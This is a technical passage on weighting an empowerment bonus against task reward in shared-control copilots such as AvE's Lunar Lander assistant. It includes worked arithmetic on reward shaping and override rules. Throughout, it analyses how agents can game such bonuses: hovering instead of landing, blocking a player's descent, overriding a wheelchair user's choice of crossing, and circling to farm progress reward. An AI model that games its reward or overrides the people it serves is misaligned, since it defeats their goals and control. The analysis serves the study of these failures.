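# Weighting empowerment and other auxiliary objectives against task reward in shared control

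## Shared control, empowerment and the weighted reward

In shared control, a person and a software agent, called the copilot, jointly operate one system, and the copilot can alter or replace the person's commands before the system carries them out. Engineers have built shared control into prosthetic wrists, robotic arms and computer cursors that people steer with muscle or brain signals. Much of the literature calls it shared autonomy, which Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, treat as the newer name for the same thing.

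A copilot can learn by trial and error from a numerical score. Part of the score, the task reward, covers the job itself, such as landing a craft safely. Designers can add an auxiliary term, multiplied by a weight, to shape how the copilot does the job. One such term is the empowerment of the person it assists, which is roughly how much their actions can affect what happens next. With a small weight on empowerment, the copilot may steady the craft and leave the person better able to steer it, but a large weight may lead it to override the person or never let the craft land.

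### Shared control and shared workspaces

Lunar Lander, a simple video game that researchers use as a test bed, illustrates shared control. The player lands a craft between two flags by firing a main thruster and two side thrusters, choosing among six thruster settings at each moment. *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) puts a copilot between the player and the craft. It builds on an earlier design that passes the player's command through unless the copilot rates it worse than the best available action by more than a set margin. In that case, the copilot overrides the player by sending its own choice to the thrusters.

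In a shared workspace, by contrast, the person and the agent act separately in one environment, and the agent cannot replace the person's actions. Du and colleagues also built a workspace of this kind, a grid where a simulated person walks towards a goal among blocks too heavy for them to move, while an assistant shifts the blocks. The assistant cannot control the person's steps, but it can still do harm by pushing a block into the wrong place.

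Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, offer a way to make the distinction exact. They split a decision into three stages: one party proposes an action, another evaluates it, and the system executes the action that results from the evaluation. In many of their examples, an AI proposes and a human approves. With a copilot, the person proposes and the software decides what happens to the proposal. A shared workspace has no evaluation stage, and each party executes the action it chose.

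Some copilots mix commands instead of replacing them. Farhadi and colleagues give the usual formula:

u_final = (1 − α) × u_human + α × u_AI

Here α is the assistance level, the machine's share of control, which ranges from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the machine has full control). If the person steers 10 degrees left, the copilot steers 20 degrees right and α is 0.3, the vehicle turns 1 degree left. The assistance level applies to each command while the system runs, but it is easy to confuse with the weight on an auxiliary term. That weight changes the score the copilot learns from during training, so it affects commands only through what the copilot has learned.

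### Reward, policy and return

Such copilots learn by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. At every time step, the agent observes the state of the system, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return.

Most methods also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a landing bonus of 100 points counts for about 61 if it is 50 steps away and about 13 if it is 200 steps away. The bonus arrives once, while an auxiliary term can add reward at every step of the flight, so the balance between them depends on γ as well as on the weight.

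### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced empowerment as a measure of how much an agent could influence what it later senses. They took the mathematics from the theory of communication. A sequence of n actions plays the part of a message, the world plays the part of a possibly noisy line, and the sensor reading n steps later is what comes out at the far end. For simplicity, suppose that the sensor shows the whole state. The mutual information between actions A and resulting state S is then the number of bits that the state carries, on average, about the actions:

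I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the resulting state, a measure in bits of how uncertain it is beforehand, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which actions the agent took. The result depends on how often the agent chooses each sequence. Empowerment removes that dependence by taking the largest value over all possible ways of choosing, a maximum that engineers call the capacity of the channel:

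E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S | s)

If a person has four actions that each reliably lead to a different, distinguishable state, choosing each action a quarter of the time maximizes the information the channel carries. The resulting state then has an entropy H(S) of log2 4 = 2 bits, and knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the state, so empowerment is 2 bits. If every action leads to the same state, H(S) and empowerment are both 0, regardless of the number of actions. If the four actions lead to two distinguishable states, empowerment is 1 bit. A copilot that ignored every command would reduce the person's empowerment to 0 bits.

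In a deterministic system, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues calculated it for an agent on an infinite square grid that can stay put or step to a neighbouring cell. The agent can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is log2 61, or about 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby blocks some routes and lowers the figure to as little as 5.86 bits. Under the same definition, a box that the agent can push, and whose position it can sense, raises the figure to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up.

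Empowerment is calculated without reference to a goal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain its appeal with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it prepares them for more situations. They stress that empowerment concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Klyubin and colleagues summarize the principle as keeping one's options open, everything else being equal. Everything else is seldom equal in a task with an end, because finishing the task can reduce the agent's options. For example, a craft that has landed can reach fewer places than one in the air.

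### Effective empowerment

The maximum in the definition ranges over every way a person might act, including ways that no person would. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead uses effective empowerment, which is the same mutual information measured under the policies that the person and the agent actually follow. It is the discounted sum, over time steps, of the mutual information between the person's current action and the state a random number of steps later.

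In the four-action case, a person who could reach four states but always presses the same button has an empowerment of 2 bits and an effective empowerment of 0, because the choice never varies and an observer learns nothing about it from the outcome. If they use two of the four buttons equally often, their effective empowerment for that step is 1 bit. Effective empowerment is also more practical, because an agent in training sees samples of what its user does but none from a hypothetical user who would use the channel to its full capacity.

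### Why AvE left the goal out

Du and colleagues turned to empowerment because the usual approach to assistance, goal inference, depends on guessing what the person wants. The agent assigns a probability to each goal on a list, updates the probabilities after every move the person makes, and helps with the most likely goal. This works well when the list is short and contains the true goal. On a long list, many goals fit the same few moves, so the agent must act while unsure. If the true goal isn't on the list, the agent can never infer it. Goal inference also relies on a model of how people pursue goals, and people who act less rationally than the model assumes will mislead the agent.

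On the grid of heavy blocks, a mistaken or uncertain assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the cell the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, and the two stayed there until time ran out. When the person started boxed in at the centre of the grid, long or wrong goal lists cut the success rate to about half. An assistant that raised the person's empowerment used no goal list, and shutting the person in with a block would lower its score.

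Du and colleagues also illustrate the idea with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that infers goals chooses door B by mistake. A robot that aims to increase the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open the other two, because A is too small for the person to fit through and D leads to the same place as C.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a partial proof that people with more empowerment are better off. Over a long enough horizon, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher lower bound on the average reward people achieve. The proof assumes that the things people might want are spread evenly over all states of the world, and that every state stays within reach. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak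 and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of how maximising empowerment can fail without such assumptions. A person has four possible goals and three steps to act, and a robot chooses which of two sets of controls will respond. One set moves the person towards the goals, while the other flips seven switches that have no effect on them. The switches allow 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits, while the useful controls allow 13, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, and the person reaches none of the goals.

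Effective empowerment would get this case right, since a person set on a goal would leave the switches alone and their actions would carry no information about what followed. But it misses a different failure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two goals that works nine times in ten, then rewire it so that pursuing either goal delivers the other. The outcomes still carry 0.9 bits about which goal the person was pursuing, but the person now never gets it. No measure that leaves out goals can detect the swap, which is a reason to keep a task reward in the score alongside the empowerment term.

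An empowerment term must also specify whose empowerment counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that an assistant maximising its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment in 106 of the 110 grid layouts tested. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective raised the bystander's reward but lowered the user's, which is the same kind of trade-off that designers face when choosing a weight.

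### The AvE reward

AvE adds the person's empowerment to the ordinary reward:

R = R_original + c_emp × E_human

R_original is the task reward, E_human is the agent's estimate of the person's empowerment in the current state, and c_emp is the empowerment term's weight, which is zero or positive. When c_emp is zero, the agent trains on the task reward alone. In their general account, Du and colleagues reserve R_original for matters unrelated to the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions. In their Lunar Lander experiment, however, the copilot's task reward depended on landing at the right site, so only the empowerment term was independent of the goal. The copilot could not observe where the site was and relied instead on a memory of the player's last 20 commands.

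The formula adds task reward and empowerment, which have different units, so c_emp sets how many points of task reward one unit of empowerment is worth. A value that suits one game is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another. Doubling every number in the task reward without changing c_emp, for example, halves the influence of the empowerment term.

### The proxy for empowerment

On a small grid, Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the person and blocks. Counting is uninformative for a lander, which moves through continuous space, because almost every trajectory ends in a slightly different place. According to *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020), the capacity of a continuous channel has a known formula only in special cases, such as a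 linear system with Gaussian noise. Approximate methods exist, but Du and colleagues judged them too slow for a copilot that has to learn while a person plays.

They used an empowerment proxy instead, a cheap stand-in adapted from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), whose method counted the discrete states that simulated runs visited. For each state of the lander, the calculation goes like this:

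1. Start a simulation from the current state.
2. Run it forward under randomly chosen actions and record where the lander ends up.
3. Repeat until there are 10 such rollouts.
4. Compute the variance of the 10 final positions, that is, how widely they scatter.
5. Multiply the variance by c_emp and add it to the task reward.

The proxy treats a wide scatter as high empowerment. Du and colleagues found that, for a swinging pendulum, it peaks when the pendulum is upright, as true empowerment was already known to do. They left a rigorous study of the proxy's properties to later work.

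The proxy assumes that noise, meaning movement the actions do not cause, is homogeneous (equally strong in every state) and that the signal-to-noise ratio is high, so most of the scatter comes from the actions. It needs these assumptions because it uses the variance of the end points, which includes noise, whereas mutual information subtracts H(S | A), the uncertainty that the actions do not explain. Suppose the actions account for a variance of 4 and noise for 0.1 in calm air, while in a gusty patch the actions account for 1 and the wind for 9. The proxy is then 4.1 in the calm air and 10 in the gusty patch, but the standard formula for a Gaussian channel gives about 2.7 bits in the calm air and less than 0.1 in the gusty patch. A copilot trained on the proxy would collect more of the bonus where the player has almost no control.

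Unlike empowerment, variance also depends on how far apart the end points are. Two end points 20 metres apart have a variance of 100 and represent 1 bit of choice. Eleven end points spaced a metre apart have a variance of only 10 but represent about 3.5 bits. Recording positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the proxy by 10,000, so c_emp would have to shrink by the same factor to leave the copilot's training unchanged.

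Another gap concerns who is acting. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the robot's policy part of the channel, so a robot that cancels the person's actions lowers the person's empowerment. The random rollouts in Lunar Lander, as Du and colleagues describe them, measure how far the craft itself could travel from its present state. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the lander's empowerment is coupled because the player and the copilot share one craft. The full bonus is given for a stable, manoeuvrable craft whether the player or the copilot got it there, and nothing in the calculation penalizes the copilot for overriding the player.

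### Other auxiliary terms, and the choice of a weight

Other auxiliary terms serve related goals through penalties. An intervention penalty discourages the copilot from changing the person's commands. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) uses a quadratic one with a weight of 1.5. A side-effect penalty discourages an agent from changing its surroundings in ways the task does not require. A reference-policy penalty discourages it from departing from a policy that its designers already consider acceptable. Work on empowerment has since moved beyond vehicles and grids. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and Tuyls, 2025) uses empowerment to train language models that help people write code.

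The designer has to give each of these terms a weight, which means deciding how much task performance to give up for it. The designer also needs a way to find a good weight without first exposing users to bad ones. A single fixed weight may not be enough. In AvE the same c_emp applies high above the ground, where steadying the craft interferes little with landing, and a metre from touchdown, where the player needs the craft to descend.

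## How the weight changes what the agent does best

AvE multiplies the empowerment bonus by the same number, c, throughout the flight. A small change in c can turn a copilot that lands the craft into one that never lands it, or one that stops the player from landing. The worked examples use made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Returns as straight lines

Let T be the task reward a policy can expect over a whole episode, and X the empowerment bonus it can expect before weighting. Its return is then:

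return = T + c × X

On a graph with c along the horizontal axis, each policy is a straight line that starts at height T and has slope X. The best policy at a given weight has the highest line there. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) show in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that these highest points form a convex curve made of straight segments, so its slope increases at each join. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable value is piecewise linear in the weights for any number of objectives.

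Suppose a copilot can fly in three ways:

| Policy | Task return | Total bonus | Return at weight c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land promptly | 100 | 200 | 100 + 200c |
| Steady the craft, then land | 95 | 300 | 95 + 300c |
| Hover until time runs out | −100 | 1,000 | −100 + 1,000c |

Two lines cross where the extra bonus exactly pays for the lost task return. For policies A and B, that weight is:

c* = (T_A − T_B) / (X_B − X_A)

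The prompt landing and the steadied landing score equally at c = 5/100 = 0.05, and the steadied landing and hovering score equally at c = 195/700, or about 0.28. The steadied landing is therefore best between those two weights. An ideal copilot lands every time at c = 0.27 and never lands at c = 0.29.

The combined score rises from 176 at c = 0.27 to 190 at c = 0.29, while the task return drops from 95 to −100, so a designer has to track the task return separately to notice the change.

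*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains the jump geometrically. If each policy is plotted by its long-run average on every objective, the achievable points fill a flat-sided solid with deterministic policies at its corners. Some corner always maximizes the weighted sum, so as the weights change, the optimum stays at one corner for a while and then moves to another.

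Some compromises are not best at any weight. If the steadied landing scored 70 on the task instead of 95, it would lose to the prompt landing at every weight below 0.3 and to hovering at every weight above about 0.24. It would need more than 75 points to be best at any weight. Roijers and colleagues give a similar example of a mine owner choosing between a site that yields one mineral, a site that yields another, and a site that yields some of both. The owner prefers the mixed site, but if its yields are low enough, no pair of prices per kilo makes it the most valuable. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that in a simple test with two objectives, training with fixed weights quickly led the policy to put all its probability on one action. The paper's authors suspect this makes compromises harder to find in more difficult tasks.

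A designer can also use crossing points to infer a range for c from a person's preferences. If someone prefers the steadied landing to the prompt one, c should be above 0.05, and if they also prefer it to hovering, c should be below 0.28. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) applies this idea to rewards with several terms, using each preference to rule out some of the possible weights.

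### Why a small weight can still help

As c rises, the best policy's total bonus can only rise or stay the same, and its task return can only fall or stay the same. To see why, let A be best at weight c1 and B at a larger weight c2. Then:

T_A + c1 × X_A ≥ T_B + c1 × X_B
T_B + c2 × X_B ≥ T_A + c2 × X_A

Adding the two lines gives (c2 − c1)(X_B − X_A) ≥ 0, so B collects at least as much bonus as A. The first line then shows that B's task return is no higher than A's.

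An ideal copilot would therefore do best at the task with a weight of zero. A positive weight can help only when training fails to produce an ideal copilot, or when the training task differs from the real one. Du and colleagues relied on the first possibility. Their copilot had to learn to infer the landing site from the player's commands, which is hard. They expected that adding the empowerment term would produce a useful assistant sooner than using the task reward alone.

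*Learning to Locomote* (2020) shows the same pattern with another per-step bonus. The study trained a simulated two-legged walker with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for each step it stayed upright, then tested all three versions without the bonus. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 did best by a clear margin. With no bonus, the walker rarely learned a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. Better training would reduce the need for the bonus in the first case but would not help in the second, where the walker was already pursuing the reward it had been given.

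### Stalling

The simplest case of stalling sets a prompt landing against hovering. Landing pays 100 points at step 200 and ends the episode. Hovering lasts until the time limit at step 1,000 and then costs 100 points. Each step in the air earns a bonus of 1, multiplied by c. With no discounting, the two returns are:

landing: 100 + 200c
hovering: −100 + 1,000c

The copilot gives up 200 points of task reward by hovering instead of landing, but it collects a bonus of c per step for another 800 steps. Hovering therefore earns more total reward than landing when c is above 200/800 = 0.25.

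Landing scores poorly here partly because the reward after an episode ends is zero. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes this as a hidden assumption in many training set-ups that biases agents against ending an episode whenever staying alive earns positive reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) observed the bias in agents rewarded at each step for resembling an expert. When every step's reward was positive, the agents did not learn the task in any of the environments tested, and their episodes always ran to the time limit.

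Giving a negative reward at every step causes the opposite problem. In the environments where an episode could end in several ways, agents trained with negative rewards finished sooner but succeeded less often. If a lander lost c points for each step in the air, crashing at step 50 for −100 points would score higher than landing at step 200 for +100 points once c exceeded about 1.33.

An agent can also stall after doing most of the job. *ViStep-RL* (2026) considers agents that gather evidence and then answer a question, with a progress score between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward at each step is the current score, the answer accounts for a fifth of the maximum score, and the episode lasts 10 steps. An agent that gathers all the evidence in the first step and never answers gets 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, while one that advances steadily and answers at the last step gets 5.5. *ViStep-RL* proves that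 a progress reward can avoid rewarding both this kind of stalling and the repeated loss and recovery of the same progress only if it rewards the change in some function of the score. AvE's bonus rewards the state itself, so a hovering craft receives it again at every step.

Before publication, an anonymous reviewer asked Du and colleagues whether their empowerment proxy gave the copilot a reason to prevent the landing, because near the goal more of the random rollouts would end in the same place and the variance would shrink. This decline in the bonus as the craft descends is separate from its loss when the craft lands and the episode ends. Du and colleagues did see hovering at high weights.

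### Discounting and delay

With γ = 0.99 per step, hovering wins only above about c = 1.0, four times the undiscounted threshold. Both policies earn the same bonus for the first 200 steps, so the comparison depends on what follows. At the moment of touchdown, landing is worth 100 points. Hovering on is worth c points now, 0.99c at the next step, and so on, for a total close to c/(1 − γ) = 100c. The threshold depends strongly on γ:

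| Discount factor γ | Weight above which hovering beats a prompt landing |
|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 5.0 |

Discounting also weakens the penalty for running out of time. At γ = 0.99, the 100 points lost at step 1,000 count for less than 0.01 points at the start of the flight. Doubling the penalty would raise the undiscounted threshold from 0.25 to 0.375 but would hardly change the discounted one.

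The comparison so far leaves out copilots that land late. Without discounting, a landing at step t returns 100 + ct, so any positive weight c makes a later landing better. A copilot that could time its landing perfectly would hover until step 999 and then touch down, for a return of 100 + 999c. Letting the time run out is better only if c exceeds 200, so a small weight would make this copilot land very late but would not stop it from landing.

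With γ = 0.99, landing at step t returns about 100c + (100 − 100c) × 0.99^t. If c is below 1, the return falls as t grows, so the copilot should land as early as it can. If c is above 1, the return rises with t, so the copilot should delay landing as long as possible. Landing at the last second would still beat timing out, but by less than 0.01 points, and a learning copilot could easily miss a difference that small.

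### A weight has units

If a designer records the bonus in units a hundred times smaller, each step in the air earns 100 instead of 1. Hovering then beats landing whenever the weight c is above 200/80,000 = 0.0025. A weight of 0.01, which was harmless before, now prevents landing, even though the craft and the player are the same.

*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) makes the same point about training. When an algorithm improves a policy using a weighted sum of objectives, the direction of each update depends on their relative sizes. The paper calls an objective's size "an arbitrary, task-dependent quantity".

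The threshold also depends on the length of a time step. Lunar Lander runs at 50 steps a second, so the limit of 1,000 steps is 20 seconds of flight. If the game ran at 100 steps a second and still gave the same bonus at each step, the agent would collect twice as much bonus in those 20 seconds, and the undiscounted threshold would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. Longer random rollouts usually increase AvE's proxy in a similar way, because the end points have more time to spread out.

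A ratio avoids the problem. It is c times the extra bonus that stalling earns, divided by the task return that stalling loses. In the undiscounted landing example, the ratio is 800c/200, and hovering has the higher total return when the ratio exceeds 1. At c = 0.1 the ratio is 0.4, and it stays at 0.4 if the units of the bonus change and c is rescaled to match. Two experiments that report only c cannot be compared this way.

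### Overriding

A copilot that would hover if left alone does not necessarily stop the player from landing. In AvE's lander, that depends on a rule from Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their copilot learns a value for every action, which is the return it expects if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. It then handles each command in three steps:

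1. Subtract the value of the worst action from every action's value, so that the worst scores 0.
2. Keep the actions that score at least (1 − α) times as much as the best.
3. Execute the action, among those kept, that is most similar to the player's command.

Reddy and colleagues use α for the copilot's tolerance of poor commands, so a higher α means less assistance, whereas in the blending formula it means more. At 1 every command passes, and at 0 the copilot allows only its own best action. Similarity is the number of thruster settings that match. If a player asks for the left thruster with the main engine off, the copilot may fire the left thruster with the engine on, so the player still steers but cannot descend.

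A simpler version of the rule passes any command whose value is within 3 points of the best action's. Suppose "descend" is worth 10 + 20c and "hover" is worth 8 + 60c, because hovering leads to three times as much later bonus. The copilot rates hovering higher when c is above 0.05. It overrides a command to descend only when the gap, 40c − 2, exceeds 3, so c must be above 0.125. At c = 0.1, descending is worth 12 points and hovering 14, so the copilot would hover by itself but lets the player descend. At c = 0.15, they are worth 13 and 17, so the copilot overrides the command.

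The actual rule sets the margin as a fraction, called the tolerance, of the gap between the best and worst actions. If the worst action is worth 0 at every weight and the tolerance is 0.3, overriding starts above c = 0.2. With a tolerance above two-thirds it never starts, because descending is always worth at least a third as much as hovering. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't affect which commands pass. A fixed margin of 3 points, by contrast, becomes stricter if the designer doubles every reward. Under either rule, changing only the bonus can affect which commands pass, because it changes the actions' values relative to one another.

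A margin that scales with the gap can also make the copilot override the player when little is at stake. High above the ground, the copilot can undo most commands a moment later, so their values are close together. Suppose the best action is worth 120 points, the worst 119.5 and the player's command 119.6. The command is only 0.4 points worse than the best action, but it scores a fifth as much once the worst action's value is subtracted from both. With a tolerance of 0.6, the copilot therefore overrides it. A fixed margin of 3 points would allow it.

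Touchdown is different because the copilot cannot undo it. With γ = 0.99, landing now is worth 100 points, crashing is worth −100 and continuing to hover is worth about 100c. Subtracting the crash value gives landing a score of 200 and hovering a score of about 100c + 100. With a tolerance of 0.6, the copilot blocks the landing only when 200 is less than 0.4 × (100c + 100), which means c is above about 4. When c is between 1 and 4, the copilot would hover forever on its own but lets the player touch down. The tolerance gives some protection against a weight that is too high, although the designer has to choose the tolerance too.

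### Controllable states and the person's influence

None of these values includes a penalty for overriding the player's commands. AvE's proxy does not add one, because its random rollouts include neither those commands nor the copilot's policy.

A copilot that passes on every command from a skilled player earns the same bonus as one that ignores every command from a beginner, if both craft follow the same path. This is because the proxy measures how controllable the craft is for anyone with direct access to the thrusters, which the beginner does not have. Overriding the player's commands can even raise the bonus if it keeps the craft in a more controllable state.

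The same reviewer gave an example where this would be dangerous. Someone in a wheelchair could cross the road at a pedestrian crossing, which almost always leads to the other side, or in traffic, which has many possible outcomes. Because the proxy counts noise as empowerment, a copilot trained on it would have an incentive to override a command to use the crossing.

Another risk is that the variance calculation could reward the copilot for altitude. The procedure, as Du and colleagues write it, flattens the end points into one list before taking the variance. If a program pooled horizontal and vertical coordinates in that list, ten rollouts that all ended at a horizontal position of 0 and a height of 10 would have a variance of 25, even though they ended at the same point. Taking the variance of each coordinate separately would avoid this.

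Effective empowerment can fall when the copilot overrides the player, because it depends on both of their policies. Suppose a player can move left, move right, hold position or descend, and each command leads to a different state. If the copilot passes every command through, the player has up to 2 bits of influence at each step. If it turns "descend" into "hold", only three outcomes remain and the maximum falls to log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it holds position whatever the command, the player has 0 bits. AvE would award the full bonus in all three cases.

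The player has zero influence only if the copilot ignores the commands completely. AvE's copilot remembers the last 20 commands, so it could replace every command and still use them to work out where to land. The player's commands would then affect where the craft went, so the measure would be above zero.

### Why measuring influence does not cure stalling

If the bonus measures the player's actual influence, the copilot loses reward by overriding the player completely. But it still has a reason to prolong the flight, because after landing the player can no longer influence the craft and the bonus stops.

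Suppose c is now the weight per bit. One copilot passes every command and lands at step 200, for a return of 100 + 400c. Another passes every command until step 200 and from then on blocks only the descent. It collects 400 bits in the first 200 steps and about 1,268 in the remaining 800, for a return of −100 + 1,668c. Without discounting, the second copilot has the higher return when c is above about 0.16. If the bonus ignored overriding and gave 2 bits at every step in the air, the threshold would be 0.125. Accounting for overriding raises the threshold by about a quarter, because blocking one command in four reduces the bonus per step by only about a fifth.

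These figures use the largest amount of information the player's commands could carry. The effective version depends on the commands the player actually gives. A player who wants to land and holds down "descend" gives no variation in commands, so a copilot that blocks the descent earns no bonus while the player persists. If the player gets frustrated and tries other buttons, the outcomes vary with the commands, and the copilot would earn the bonus from the player's attempts to get past it.

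The grid experiments in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* do not show how often this stalling happens. When a person reaches a goal there, they receive a point and a new goal appears elsewhere, so finishing never ends their influence. A lander task that ends at touchdown is a harder test because landing does end the person's influence. Changing how the reward treats the end of an episode would address stalling more directly than changing how it measures influence.

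### Goals that require giving up options

Some goals reduce a person's options even if the episode continues. Suppose a person on a large open grid wants to reach the end of a dead-end tunnel one cell wide. In the open, their five-step empowerment is about 5.93 bits, as on Klyubin and colleagues' grid. At the end of the tunnel they can reach only six cells in five steps, so it falls to about 2.58 bits. If reaching the goal is worth 10 points and the person then stays there for 100 steps, the loss of 3.35 bits per step outweighs the goal's reward when the weight c is above about 0.03.

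In a shared workspace, the assistant can leave the tunnel blocked, but it cannot stop the person from entering if the tunnel is clear. In shared control, it can override the command to enter. Measuring influence through the copilot's policy doesn't help much, because the tunnel limits the person's options even when the copilot passes on every command.

The horizon of the empowerment calculation matters if the tunnel leads somewhere. A five-step calculation from the entrance of a ten-cell tunnel cannot reach the room on the other side, so the tunnel looks like a dead end. A calculation long enough to reach the room would count its cells and make the tunnel more attractive. If the tunnel is a true dead end, no horizon makes the goal look better than open ground. The copilot will then enter only if the task reward or the person's commands favor it and the empowerment weight is too small to override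 them.

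## Alternatives to a fixed weight

A designer may want an empowerment term for different reasons. It can help a half-trained copilot learn to land, after which it is no longer needed. It can limit the copilot's behaviour, allowing any landing that leaves the player enough control. Or the designer may value the player's control in itself and accept somewhat worse task performance to preserve it. Each purpose suits a different way of combining empowerment with task reward, but AvE's fixed weight does not distinguish between them.

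### Potential-based shaping

An aid to learning should leave the best policy as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus does this if it equals the change in some function of the state. The function Φ(s) is the potential, and a step from state s to state s′ earns:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An empowerment bonus could take this form with Φ(s) = c × E(s). The copilot would then gain reward when the craft became more controllable and lose reward when it became less so. AvE instead rewards every step in a controllable state. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls a bonus equal to the current value of Φ "direct" shaping, as opposed to one that rewards increases in Φ.

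To see why the potential form works, write Φ_t for the potential at step t and suppose the episode ends at step N. The discounted total of the bonus is:

(γΦ_1 − Φ_0) + γ(γΦ_2 − Φ_1) + … + γ^(N−1)(γΦ_N − Φ_(N−1)) = γ^N Φ_N − Φ_0

Every potential in the sum except the first and last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ_0. The copilot cannot change the starting state, so the total is the same for every policy.

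Suppose γ is 0.99 and the potential is 10 everywhere in the air. Each step of hovering then earns 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, and touchdown earns −10. A copilot that lands at once gets −10. One that lands at step 200 loses about 8.66 points to hovering and, after discounting, about 1.34 at touchdown, for a total of −10. Hovering forever gives the same total. Hovering therefore earns nothing extra, however large c is, and the best time to land depends only on the task reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that single steps around a loop can still earn a positive bonus, although no policy can raise its total by looping.

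Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues, shows how a bonus for progress can keep a bicycle from reaching its goal. The bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point per move. If every move towards the goal earns 3 extra points, riding forward gains 2 and riding back loses 1, so the bicycle scores best by going back and forth forever. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, riding back also forfeits 3 points. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for driving towards a goal but not penalised for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

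Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in general, although another kind can be safe in tasks with certain features. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes such a task, in which an agent reproduces a dictated sequence. Each correct symbol increases the task reward and never reduces the bonus, so under mild conditions on γ no positive weight changes the best policy. Landing doesn't have this feature, because success ends the bonus.

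The requirement that the potential be zero at the end of every episode is easy to overlook. Suppose landing sets the potential to zero but running out of time does not. Without discounting, the bonus for landing is −Φ_0 and the bonus for hovering at a constant potential is 0. If the task return is 100 for landing and −100 for hovering, hovering has the higher total return once Φ_0 exceeds 200. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately drops the requirement because, in a task whose only reward is at the goal, a zero final potential gives every run that misses the goal the same return. Its method keeps non-zero final potentials to speed up learning, but loses the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

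Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to stall, but it also removes any lasting protection for the player. The value of each action changes like this:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Using the player's empowerment as a potential Φ(s) subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a given state. AvE's override rule depends only on the differences between action values, so once training is complete, the copilot overrides exactly the commands it would have overridden without the empowerment term. If the task reward alone leads it to take the controls from a slow player, it will still do so with the term added.

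*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial action values include the potential. Shaping is thus a first guess at how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects. Klassen recommends a guess close to the state's true value. For instance, in a grid where four moves in five succeed, the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 estimates the number of steps left. Empowerment is a doubtful guess for a lander, since it is high when the craft is in the air and falls near the ground. A copilot might start out preferring to hover and have to unlearn this, and it could keep the preference if training stopped early.

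A designer can also convert an existing bonus into potential form. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives a method that works for any bonus, including one that depends on the history of the episode. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the method waits until the last step and then subtracts all the bonus the agent has accumulated. A copilot could collect AvE's bonus throughout the flight and lose it at the end. However, discounting can make the final subtraction very large. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 1 per step, cancelling the discounted total after 1,000 steps takes a final reward of about −2.3 million. A learning algorithm would have to connect that penalty with choices made hundreds of steps earlier.

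### A floor on empowerment

A designer who wants lasting protection can make it a condition. With T for the expected task return and X for the expected total empowerment, as before, the copilot's problem becomes:

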